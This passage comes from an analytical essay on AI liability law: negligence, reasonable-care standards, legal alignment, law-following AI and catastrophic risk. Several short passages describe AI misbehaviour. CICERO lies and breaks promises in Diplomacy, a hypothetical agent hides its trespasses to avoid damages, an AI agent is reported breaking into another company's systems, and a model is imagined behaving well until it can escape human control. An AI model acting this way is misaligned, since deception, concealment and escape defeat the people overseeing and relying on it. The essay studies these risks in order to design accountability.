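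These theories can disagree about who should win. Fletcher discusses *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 case in which a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm. Putting out to sea would have been foolhardy, but staying did $500 of damage to the dock. By a cost-benefit test, the captain acted reasonably, so the dock's owner should have borne the loss. On Fletcher's theory, the shipowner should pay because the ship endangered the dock far more than the dock endangered the ship, and the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that he must. An economist could accept this ruling, because a shipowner who has to pay for the dock will still tie up there in a storm if the ship is worth more. But the economist could also accept the opposite ruling, which Fletcher would think unjust.

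Fairness can also be the more lenient standard for the defendant. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a cab driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman, and the cab rolled on near a crowd of pedestrians. Fletcher thinks this put more life at risk than it protected, so a strict comparison of costs and benefits would condemn it. The court excused the driver because nobody could fairly expect him to sit still with a gun pointed at him.

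The two camps also disagree about the robots. If an injury is valued at $50,000, an economist would call medium speed reasonable and, under negligence, leave the four injured pedestrians to pay their own hospital bills. Fletcher would probably say that the robot company owes all four compensation, because people walking to the shops pose no similar danger to it. But his theory requires judgments too. If nearly everyone in town orders medicine by robot, one could argue that the townspeople impose this risk on each other and should accept it, as drivers do. Fletcher admits that it can be hard to determine which risks are reciprocal.

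Wright reports that other research has found a test in British cases that falls between these positions, under which a precaution is required unless its cost is disproportionate to the risk. Slowing the robots from medium speed costs $250,000 and prevents $150,000 of injuries. The Hand formula doesn't require the company to do this, but the British test might, because a judge could decide that the cost is not disproportionate. Each of these tests is a respectable account of what "reasonable" means, and a legislature that writes only "reasonable care" into a statute hasn't chosen between them.

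### Leaving the choice until later

A legislature can pass a law about robot speeds without deciding how fast robots should go. The legal economist Louis Kaplow explained how in the 1990s, when he distinguished rules from standards. A rule, such as a limit of four miles an hour on pavements, tells people what they may do before they act. A standard, such as a ban on unreasonable speed, gets most of its content afterwards, when a court applies it to what somebody did. Kaplow was mainly interested in cost. A good rule takes lawmakers more work to write, but people who live under a standard pay for legal advice and litigation each time its meaning matters. Rules therefore make sense for things that happen often and in much the same way.

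By that reasoning, delivery robots are well suited to a rule because they make thousands of nearly identical trips. A general-purpose AI model is much less suited to one, because it may help with a tax return in the morning and a chemistry problem in the afternoon. Nobody could write down a limit for everything it might do, so it is sensible to rely on a standard of reasonable care. But doing so postpones the choice of values and leaves it to judges and juries.

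In American courts, according to Lawfare, a jury usually decides what was reasonable, unless a statute has fixed the answer in advance, as traffic laws do. Hand thought juries should decide because their verdicts were the most likely to match "commonly accepted standards, real or fancied". That is a respectable democratic argument, but it only addresses who should choose the values.

Hand didn't always let juries decide. In *Conway v. O'Brien*, a passenger sued her driver for cutting a bend on the wrong side of a quiet Vermont road at fifteen miles an hour. State law allowed her to recover damages only if he had been grossly negligent. The jury found for her, but Hand overturned the verdict. He wrote that most drivers sometimes take that chance on a back road, and that "in the hierarchy of guilt such carelessness does not stand high". Hand and the jury had the same facts about the bend and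 the speed but disagreed about how much blame the driver deserved.

AI companies have less guidance than O'Brien had. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the United States has no single federal standard of care for AI and expects courts to piece one together from various sources. The newsletter Hyperdimensional makes a similar point about software generally. It suggests a compromise in which the industry or a standards body would write best practices, and companies that met them would be largely safe from lawsuits. This would give developers more certainty, but it would also let whoever wrote the best practices decide how much danger the public must accept.

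Shielding developers from liability would not be neutral either. A reader of Hyperdimensional pointed out in a comment that if a careless developer injures a stranger, someone has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the stranger is a policy choice.

The reasonable care standard lets legislators put off deciding how to weigh the risk to toddlers against the harm of late medicine, but the robot company can't wait for a jury to decide. Its engineers have to set a speed before the first delivery, so they must guess what jurors would think. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the standard offers useful guidelines for how AI systems should behave. A developer who followed this advice would still be specifying values, using the law as their source, because they would have to train into the model some view of what reasonable people do, including in situations where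 reasonable people disagree.

### Comparing an AI with people and with other AIs

Courts traditionally judge a defendant against what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. The equivalent for a machine is unclear. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) argues that ordinary human conduct would set too low a bar, because an AI system can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing it with other AI systems often won't work either, because there may be too few of them to show what is normal.

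Diamantis proposes that an AI system count as negligent if it causes injuries at a higher rate than the combined rate for all the humans and AIs doing the same kind of thing. A court could use this measure even where only one or two comparable systems exist. Companies would have a reason to release a system that lowered the combined rate and to hold back one that raised it. The standard would also rise automatically as better systems came into use. For anyone who hopes to keep values out of court, the main attraction is that a judge could apparently apply the measure by counting.

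But a court has to decide what to count. Suppose the robots injure four people per 100,000 miles and human couriers injure three, which makes the robots look negligent. If the robots' average trip is one mile and the couriers' is two, then the robots injure four people per 100,000 deliveries and the couriers six, which makes the robots look safe. Somebody would also have to decide whether "the same kind of thing" includes couriers on motor scooters, and whether a grazed knee counts as much as a broken hip.

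The measure also builds in whatever balance people already strike between speed and safety. If couriers drive recklessly, a slightly less reckless robot passes. A robot that was slightly more dangerous than the couriers but got heart medicine to patients in half the time would fail, although it might pass under the Hand formula. Diamantis's test gives safety priority over every other benefit, but only up to the level of safety that people happen to have reached.

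Ramakrishnan has a different objection to statistical baselines, which he illustrates with medicine. If nearly all competent doctors use a certain model to diagnose an illness, and it misdiagnoses a patient, a court that compares the model's error rate with the doctors' error rate will mostly be comparing the model with itself. The model will pass, and the patient will have to try to prove that her doctor was negligent even though he used the same tool as everyone else.

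Diamantis's combined rate gets closer to the model's own error rate as doctors use the model more. Suppose the model is wrong in 6% of cases and doctors working without it are wrong in 4%. If doctors use the model for half of all diagnoses, the combined rate is 5%, and the model is clearly worse than average. If they use it for 95% of diagnoses, the combined rate is 5.9%, and a court would struggle to tell the difference from bad luck. If they use it for every diagnosis, the combined rate equals the model's own, however poor the model is. So the circularity sets in gradually and is worst for the most widely used systems.

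Ramakrishnan also argues that general-purpose models often have no natural comparison group. He imagines an AI assistant that runs a smart home, malfunctions and burns the house down. No human job is much like the assistant's. A court could compare it with other AI assistants, but would have to decide whether to use those with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same range of tasks, and whether to include the software that other companies have built around the model. He sees no principled way to choose. This objection to using statistics is weaker for narrow systems such as delivery robots, whose task is well defined.

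Ramakrishnan's answer, as in his poisonous mushroom example, is to judge the developer instead of the model. This avoids the need for a standard for a reasonable machine, but the developer's choices involve the same kind of trade-off. He gives the example of a developer releasing a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer could train the model so that bad actors cannot use it to start a pandemic, but this would unavoidably make it less useful for legitimate biological research. He prefers negligence to products liability here partly because products liability tends to focus on what consumers expect, while negligence covers everyone the developer might foreseeably injure. That seems fairer to bystanders, but a jury would still need to decide how much research to give up for how much protection, and there are no accident statistics to consult.

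### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on theory

Defenders of liability can accept much of this and answer that courts can still decide cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that judges who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on the outcome of a particular case, and that this is how courts keep working in a society with deep moral disagreements. He called these "incompletely theorized agreements".

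In an example from Fletcher's article, two people are driving normally and their cars collide. Fletcher can say that neither owes the other anything because each imposed the same risk on the other, and an economist can reach the same conclusion by arguing that ordinary driving is worth its risks. The judge can dismiss the case without choosing between the two explanations.

Some AI cases should be just as easy. Ramakrishnan describes a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and one that tells a psychotic man that his mother really is plotting to kill him. He suggests that when a model behaves this badly, courts should let a jury find the developer negligent based on the behaviour alone, without proof of what the developer did wrong. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept that. As such verdicts accumulate, developers learn what courts won't tolerate, and nobody has to write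 a theory of value first.

Sunstein's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks courts need a complete moral theory before they can decide anything, but it is a weaker defence of the original proposal. People agree about the chatbot and the child because the case is extreme. They don't agree on whether the robots should run at medium or slow, or on how much biological research to give up for a safer model, and a developer has to settle thousands of questions like these whether or not anyone ever sues. Where agreement does build up case by case, the courts are gradually specifying values themselves, though they may do it better than a committee of engineers would.

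The other reply is that courts ask much narrower questions than the critics imagine. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if he ran someone over in his SUV, the court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether his trip was worth the danger to other people. Jurors can answer these questions without a view on how to weigh one person's convenience against another's safety.

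Juries can answer narrow questions about a driver's care because other people have already weighed the risks against the benefits. A jury can ask whether Weil was speeding because a legislature or highway agency set a limit, and it can ask whether he was drunk because voters and lawmakers decided long ago that driving home from the bar wasn't worth the deaths. Pavement robots and frontier AI models have few such settled limits. If a court wants a similarly narrow question about an AI developer, it will probably have to ask whether the developer ran the tests that other developers run, and so will adopt the industry's own opinion of how much safety is enough.

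Ramakrishnan's version of negligence is also much broader than Weil's, because a court asks whether it was reasonable to release a model at all. Courts that follow Ramakrishnan will face large questions like this one openly. If they keep to narrower questions, they will in effect answer the large ones in the developer's favour, because a developer who has taken the usual precautions won't have to pay for the harm its model does.

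Weil criticises negligence as too narrow. A developer might take every usual precaution with a model that it shouldn't be releasing yet, and a court that asked only about precautions would miss this. Weil sees this as another reason to prefer strict liability.

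## The case for letting law supply the values

Some legal scholars accept that courts must make value judgments to apply a standard like reasonable care, and they don't consider this a flaw in the law. Somebody has to decide how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for faster deliveries by robot, and these scholars argue that legislators, judges and jurors have a better claim to decide it than employees of the company that owns the robots. They want developers to take an AI system's values from the law before releasing it, and still to pay if it causes harm. Kolt and colleagues use the term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods.

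This gives up the original proposal's main attraction, because developers would again have to specify values in advance, though they would no longer have to invent them. Kolt and colleagues point out that people in a working democracy can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, and that officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Few companies offer the public anything similar when they write principles for their models.

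Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, claims that in democracies law is more legitimate than any competing set of norms. He concedes that American law comes partly from a gerrymandered Congress, presidents who lost the national vote and an unelected Supreme Court. Even so, someone who thinks robots drive too fast can vote against the councillor who set their speed limit, but not against the engineer who trained them.

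### Contracts with gaps

The idea that outside norms could complete an AI system's instructions comes partly from the study of contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a developer training an AI system with an employer hiring a worker. Ideally, the employer would write what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the worker receives for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

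Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on something nobody can verify. Sometimes people leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar gaps in reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training, and conclude that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would need to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and response.

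Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main example from earlier research on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker would walk round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that her employer might charge her for the vase or fire her, and she would probably feel ashamed of breaking it. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to her contract. The researchers conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on outside norms in the same way.

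They consider loading one community's norms into the robot as impossible as writing the complete contract. The robot would instead need some way of finding out what the people around it expect. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery.

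Research on contracts also suggests a danger in relying on damages alone. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A school may therefore do better with a flat salary. Damages count broken wrists but not pedestrians' fear, so a company that trains its robots hard to minimize damages may get robots that are worse at everything else pedestrians care about.

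### What developers could borrow from the law

Kolt and colleagues describe three "pathways" by which developers could use law. The first is to use legal rules as a source of content. An AI agent that builds a website would check licences and ask permission before copying someone's photographs, even though copyright law places no duties on the agent itself. The second is to borrow the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules. If a developer has instructed a model to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify who runs some anonymous social media accounts, the model could compare the request with earlier cases and consider the instruction's purpose. The third is to copy legal structures. Developers could use the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to teach a financial assistant to stay within the authority its user gave it, avoid conflicts of interest,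 and ask when its instructions are unclear.

Boeglin thinks people have mostly treated law as an umpire that penalizes badly aligned AI, when it could also be a coach. He divides alignment into four problems and illustrates them with a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a night when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000.

He calls the first problem control, meaning getting the assistant to adopt the user's goals while leaving it some discretion. Agency law handles this by limiting what an agent may do without permission and by imposing duties of obedience and loyalty. Orientation is the problem of whose goals count. The assistant should serve the user, so it shouldn't choose a worse room because its developer earns a commission on it. The answer is different in other settings. For example, the makeup brand Iconic London has tried a chatbot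 that haggles with shoppers over prices, and nobody would expect it to get the shopper the best possible deal.

"Divination" is Boeglin's word for working out what people want from what they say and do. Lawyers have long interpreted instructions using their purpose, past dealings and the customs of a trade, which would help the assistant guess whether this user wants to be near the race. The remaining problem is ethics, and here criminal law would rule out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user wouldn't mind.

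Law helps most with control, orientation and divination, because courts have spent centuries on disputes between people and those who act for them. It helps less with the robots' speed, which depends on what the company owes to strangers. Boeglin replies that courts have ruled on "reasonableness" so often that a model has plenty of examples to learn from, including cases where judges rejected an industry's own habits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, a court held that tugs without radios were badly equipped even though most of the industry did not carry them. A model could learn from this that common practice isn't always good enough, but it would still have to guess how a court would apply the point to pavement robots, because there are hardly any cases about them.

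### Law-following AI

Legal duties currently fall on people and on organizations that act through people. An animal, for example, cannot break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that lawmakers place legal duties directly on AI agents. These duties would be about as broad as people's, but the agents would have no rights in return. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation, calls this combination of duties without legal personhood the proposal's central innovation.

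Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code, which works badly for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have removed this obstacle. A capable agent could read the statutes and cases for itself, keep up with changes, and consult a lawyer on hard questions.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring AI agents to follow the law, as a complement to liability where liability is weak. Their main example is government. A civil servant may refuse an unlawful order, but an AI agent designed only to follow instructions would carry it out, and victims may be unable to sue afterwards because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. The proposal would therefore require anyone deploying an agent in such a setting to show beforehand that it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure about requiring this elsewhere.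 They don't insist on obedience to every law, and give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law.

The field is young. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming that they reached a consensus.

### Damages as a price and law as a norm

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever they expect this to serve the user's interests. If its user has to pay for the harm it does, a henchman will avoid harm that victims can easily detect and trace. It is the software equivalent of Holmes's "bad man", and a company might end up with one if it trained an agent only to keep legal bills low.

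Suppose the robot company's agent finds a shortcut across a private garden. Each crossing saves the company $3 and does $20 of damage to the lawn. If the owner always found out and claimed the $20, an agent that treated damages as a cost and an agent that treated the rule against trespass as binding would both stay out. But suppose the owner traces only one crossing in ten to the company. The expected cost of a crossing falls to $2, so the cost-minimizing agent takes the shortcut every time, while the rule-following agent still goes around.

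A court could respond by awarding ten times the damage. At $200 for each crossing the owner traces, the expected cost returns to $20 and the shortcut is no longer worth taking. But the cost-minimizing agent can make itself harder to catch. If it crosses only at night or when the owner is on holiday, so that the owner traces one crossing in a hundred, the expected cost is $2 again. Higher damages give this agent a stronger reason to stay out of the garden, but also a stronger reason to hide its crossings, whereas the rule-following agent has none to hide.

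An agent can treat a rule as binding without following it blindly. Suppose crossing someone's garden is the only quick way to get an adrenaline injector to a person who can't breathe. An agent that knows only "no trespassing" will go around and arrive too late. One that knows more law will cross, because courts generally allow people to enter someone else's land in an emergency, though they may have to pay for any damage.

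The legal economist Robert Cooter explained the general distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is a payment for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Cooter thought prices work better when lawmakers can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, while sanctions work better when lawmakers know how people should behave but can't easily put a figure on each violation. By this test, damages for accidental injuries can reasonably work as a price, since the town wants its robots to keep moving and a court can roughly value a broken wrist. Fraud and extortion are better suited to sanctions, because few people think a company should be free to commit them whenever it can afford to.

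A price for breaking a rule leaves out what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view", which is treating the rule itself as a reason to act. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined an observer who watches a traffic signal and reports only that cars will probably stop when it turns red. The observer misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Hart contrasted these drivers with people who obey only to avoid a penalty. Kolt and colleagues suggest that something like the internal point of view could keep an AI system from obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Nobody has shown that a model can accept a rule in Hart's sense, but the garden's owner only needs an agent that doesn't weigh the rule against $3.

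Such an agent is hard to train because developers train models with rewards and penalties, which work rather like prices. Boeglin discusses CICERO, an AI system Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Meta trained it to be honest, but betraying an ally at the right moment can win the game, and CICERO lied and broke its promises. Boeglin suggests that designers give such a system no reward for a win gained by deception, much as courts make wrongdoers hand over their profits. This would help only when the designers notice the deception. If they catch one lie in ten, the model faces the same calculation as the agent at the edge of the garden.

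A law-following agent can also end up treating liability as a price wherever the law is unclear. Boeglin quotes a procedure from O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), an early version of the proposal. The agent doesn't take actions that are clearly illegal. If an action may be illegal, the agent gets an opinion from a human or AI counsellor, then weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to its user. Whether a robot's speed is reasonable will nearly always be uncertain, so a robot using this procedure would set its speed much as Casey's liability-minimizing company would. The later article by O'Keefe and colleagues leaves open how much legal risk an agent should take.

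### Objections to relying on law

Critics object that existing law is often unjust and protects people who already have power and money. Boeglin answers that the remedy is to reform the law for everyone, and that any other set of norms would be harder to apply and less legitimate. This is a fair reply about a flawed tax code in a democracy, but it doesn't work for laws that support slavery or genocide, which Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system must clearly refuse to follow. Somebody then has to decide which laws are bad enough to disobey, using a standard other than the law in question.

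Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as a possible backstop, but Boeglin notes that countries disagree about rights to things like housing and healthcare, and that few everyday dilemmas involve torture or slavery. Letting AI systems choose their own exceptions would also be risky, because it could undermine the equal application of the law. Kolt and colleagues also warn that if AI systems begin drafting statutes and deciding cases, they could help write the rules meant to constrain them.

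A second objection is that law leaves out most of what people care about. Kolt and colleagues agree, and call legal alignment a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. A commenter on O'Keefe's early post doubted that legal alignment was even a useful minimum, since an AI system that wanted what people want would already follow any obviously good law. That may be true of such a system, but nobody yet knows how to build one reliably, and a minimum is most useful when the rest of the training has failed.

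Boeglin adds that AI systems will mostly act for somebody, and that person can decide many of the questions the law leaves open. This works for the hotel booking, where the user choosing between price and location also pays for the room and sleeps in it. It works less well for the delivery robots, which act for the company but frighten pedestrians who have no legal claim. Boeglin rejects Casey's view that minimizing liability is enough, and says developers can and should adopt further ethical commitments. His example is hate speech, which is generally legal in the United States but which a developer may still forbid its model to produce.

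Law also assumes that it governs humans. Legislators write rules expecting that people will sometimes break them and that the police will overlook some violations. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit, even with a dying passenger, would obey the law more strictly than many legislators intended. Whether an act is a crime often depends on intent, which is hard to establish for a model. Some conduct is harmless when one trader does it but might destabilize a market if a million fast agents did it at once.

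Boeglin admits that these arguments "cannot be easily dismissed" and that some legal concepts may fit AI badly, but he thinks many will still be useful. For example, an AI system may have no wish to enrich itself, but its developer might, so a rule against conflicts of interest would still make sense. He answers the fear that hundreds of thousands of legal provisions would paralyse an agent by suggesting that the agent could concentrate on laws that authorities regularly enforce and that carry serious penalties. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the bad man's reasoning, because the agent would again be considering how likely and how severe the penalty is.

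Laws differ between countries. Suppose a Californian company's model, running on servers in Ireland, helps a user in Singapore write an article about a politician in Brazil. Any of the four countries' defamation laws might apply. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a model could use the existing legal rules for choosing between jurisdictions, along with location data and regularly updated legal databases, though they admit this would be complicated. Boeglin sees the variation as partly an advantage, because countries that don't want American values in their AI systems could have models that follow their own laws. But it also worries him, because some of those laws discriminate by race, religion or sex.

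### Statutes, company documents and auditors

Some lawmakers have begun to describe AI behaviour in terms borrowed from human law. Kolt and colleagues quote California's SB 53, which deals with transparency about frontier AI, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The risks they cover include conduct by a frontier model that, if "committed by a human, would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft". This wording lets legislators refer to acts that nearly everyone already agrees are wrong, without deciding whether a model can be guilty of a crime. But it describes a risk and places no duty on the model itself. It also covers only the easy cases, and doesn't help a developer decide how much useful biological research to give up for a safer model.

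Developers still answer most such questions in their own documents, where law has played a modest role. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's published specification has required its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's original "constitution" for its model Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the revised version no longer incorporates such texts.

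Company documents contain vague terms too. Kolt and colleagues note that although OpenAI's 2025 specification ranked its rules in a "chain of command", a model could still face hard choices about which rule or value to put first. A principle such as "uphold fairness" came with only a few short scenarios to explain it. This is a standard in Kaplow's terms, and it leaves as much to interpretation as "reasonable care" does. But a court interprets reasonable care in public, after hearing from the injured person, while a company mostly interprets its own document through training that outsiders can't see.

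Outside auditors could open some of this to scrutiny. Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to have their systems tested for legal compliance before and after release, with independent third parties taking part and the results made public. They add that research on such tests is only beginning, and that several existing tests cover narrow subjects such as European data protection law. To check conduct that the law doesn't cover, an auditor would need another standard, as Lechterman's account of accountability implies, and the nearest one is the company's own document.

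## The case that liability comes too late for catastrophic harm

The robot company's machines hit a few pedestrians a year. The company pays them damages and can slow its robots down if the bills get too high. Courts can cope with this harm because each injury is small and the company survives to pay for it. A general-purpose AI model might do far greater harm, for example by helping someone make and release a virus that kills a million people. A court could respond only after those people had died, whether the developer took its standards from a statute or from its own engineers.

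Critics who say that liability comes too late for catastrophic harm raise four problems. The developer may be unable to pay. There may be no victims or courts left to make it pay. Money may be unable to undo the loss. And society may never get the chance to use what it learns from the disaster. People often treat these problems as a single argument, but they apply to disasters of different sizes and call for different remedies.

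### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages it would owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to prevent an accident that would leave him owing $100,000 than one that would leave him owing $30,000, because he loses everything either way. He also has little reason to insure himself fully, because seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would go towards the $70,000 he could never have paid. Ordinary businesses can face the same problem. Shavell mentions fires in hotels and nightclubs, which can do more damage than the owners are worth.

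Judgment-proof companies take too little care, and they also take up dangerous activities they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only its $100 million. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose that a developer is worth $20 billion and that its models have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk:

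| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected damages the developer pays | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Society would gain $5 billion from a precaution that costs $1 billion, but the developer would save only $100 million. A developer that considers only its own money won't take the precaution, even if it is certain that victims would sue and win.

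A developer would have to be worth $200 billion before this precaution paid for itself. Some technology companies are worth more than that, but they face the same problem with costlier precautions. If halving the risk cost $4 billion, it would still be a bargain for society, but it would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $800 billion.

Victims might also collect much less than the company was worth before the disaster. An AI developer's market value depends largely on investors' expectations of future profits, and a catastrophe could quickly end those expectations. Even a company that could pay would not always have to. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

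Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where proper care removes a company's liability instead of only making it less likely. In the example, taking the precaution would then save the developer $200 million instead of $100 million, which is still far less than $1 billion.

Ramakrishnan counts this difference as a reason to prefer negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but is more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful enough, which would save it from bankruptcy.

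Another of his examples suggests how much negligence can achieve. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and it can choose among three safety regimes. The costs and risks below are his, and the other columns follow from them:

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Expected harm | Developer's expected damages under strict liability | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
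| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which has the lowest total in the last column. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer upgrades, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the basic regime's $60 million total. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, as they would under the Hand formula, complying costs $200 million. The developer then does better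 to stay with the basic regime, even though a court will find it negligent if a catastrophe occurs.

Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes. But by his figures, a company that simply minimizes its expected costs would adopt the advanced regime and not the comprehensive one. A court would therefore get more safety from this developer by requiring only the advanced regime than by requiring the comprehensive one. Executives who fear bankruptcy might still pay for the comprehensive regime. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practices might save the company in court.

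### Gambling under the threat of insolvency

Ramakrishnan also argues that liability can make a developer more reckless after it has done serious harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. During that time, a developer that expects to owe more than it owns has little more to lose by taking further risks.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion faces $100 billion in claims and is almost certain to lose. If it carries on as before, its owners will end up with nothing. It could instead rush out a new model that has a one-in-ten chance of earning $150 billion and will otherwise do another $50 billion of harm. On average, the release earns $15 billion and does $45 billion of harm, a net loss to society of $30 billion. But it is worth an average of $7 billion to the owners, because they have a one-in-ten chance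 of keeping $70 billion after the company pays every claim. If the model fails, they end up with nothing, as they would have without the release.

Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". He thinks a negligence standard would reduce the temptation, because the developer would have some chance of winning the original case and might worry that further recklessness would turn the jury against it. He doesn't think the hope of a government bailout would remove the temptation, because the executives who make these decisions could still lose their money and reputations if the company became insolvent. Developers are already racing to build superhuman AI, and he fears that one in financial trouble might race even faster.

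### Nobody left to sue

Even Weil accepts that nobody could sue over human extinction. A lesser catastrophe might leave survivors but no working courts. In either case, the developer's wealth and insurance would make no difference.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that humans created, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the people in charge had to decide using what they knew then. If the atmosphere had ignited, no court would have survived to hear the case, and since it didn't, nobody could sue over having been exposed to the danger. Damages for igniting the atmosphere therefore couldn't have influenced the decision, however high a legislature had set them.

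A developer's executives have some reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit, because they would die in the catastrophe too. But an executive who considers only her own interests will weigh her life and her family's against what she stands to gain, and ignore the lives of billions of other people. She may also believe that the risk is much smaller than it is.

### Losses that money cannot undo

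The argument from irreversible loss is weak on its own, because it would apply equally to a single fatal road accident. Courts award damages for deaths even though money can't reverse them, and the prospect of paying those damages gives companies a reason to be careful.

Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that compensation can't be the main reason for having liability, because insurance provides it much more cheaply. By several estimates, the legal system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. He thinks liability must be justified largely by the incentive it creates to reduce risk, and this incentive doesn't depend on whether money can repair the loss.

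Irreversibility is a bigger problem for people like Keating, who think people have a responsibility to those they injure. If a model helps someone kill everyone in a town, paying the victims' distant relatives hardly discharges that responsibility. Some losses also have no one who can claim for them. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes disasters that leave some people alive but permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Many of the people who would lose out haven't been born, so they can't sue.

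### No chance to learn from the disaster

Courts and companies learn from accidents. After a few robots have skidded into pedestrians, every robot company knows to test its robots on wet pavements, and a jury can find a company careless if it doesn't. The hope that judges will work out good standards for AI case by case depends on this kind of learning.

Bostrom argues that people learned to cope with danger through long experience with hazards that humanity as a whole survived, including poisonous foods, epidemics, the world wars, Chernobyl and Bhopal. He calls a disaster "endurable" if the people affected can recover and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. If a terminal disaster strikes all of humanity, nobody will be able to use the lesson, so he thinks people can't deal with existential risks by waiting to see what goes wrong and then fixing it. One of the risks he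 lists is a superintelligent AI whose makers mistakenly give it the wrong goals.

This argument covers only the worst disasters, and people may be able to learn about those from smaller failures. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, developers could learn something about containing agents from an incident that killed no one. Weil hopes courts could use such near misses to impose punitive damages for the larger risk. But he warns that a model that understood its situation might behave well until it had a real chance to escape human control, in which case there might be no smaller failures to learn from.

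### When to regulate instead

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between the two:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand a danger better than officials do, liability is attractive because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies.
- **Ability to pay.** If a company couldn't pay for the harm it might do, this favours regulation.
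- **Chance of a lawsuit.** If victims are unlikely to sue, this favours regulation too. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of AI, and who may never learn that AI was involved.
- **Administrative costs.** These often favour liability, because people go to court only after harm has occurred, while regulators usually have to supervise companies that never hurt anyone.

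Shavell concluded that existing practice broadly makes sense by these criteria. Governments leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulate activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

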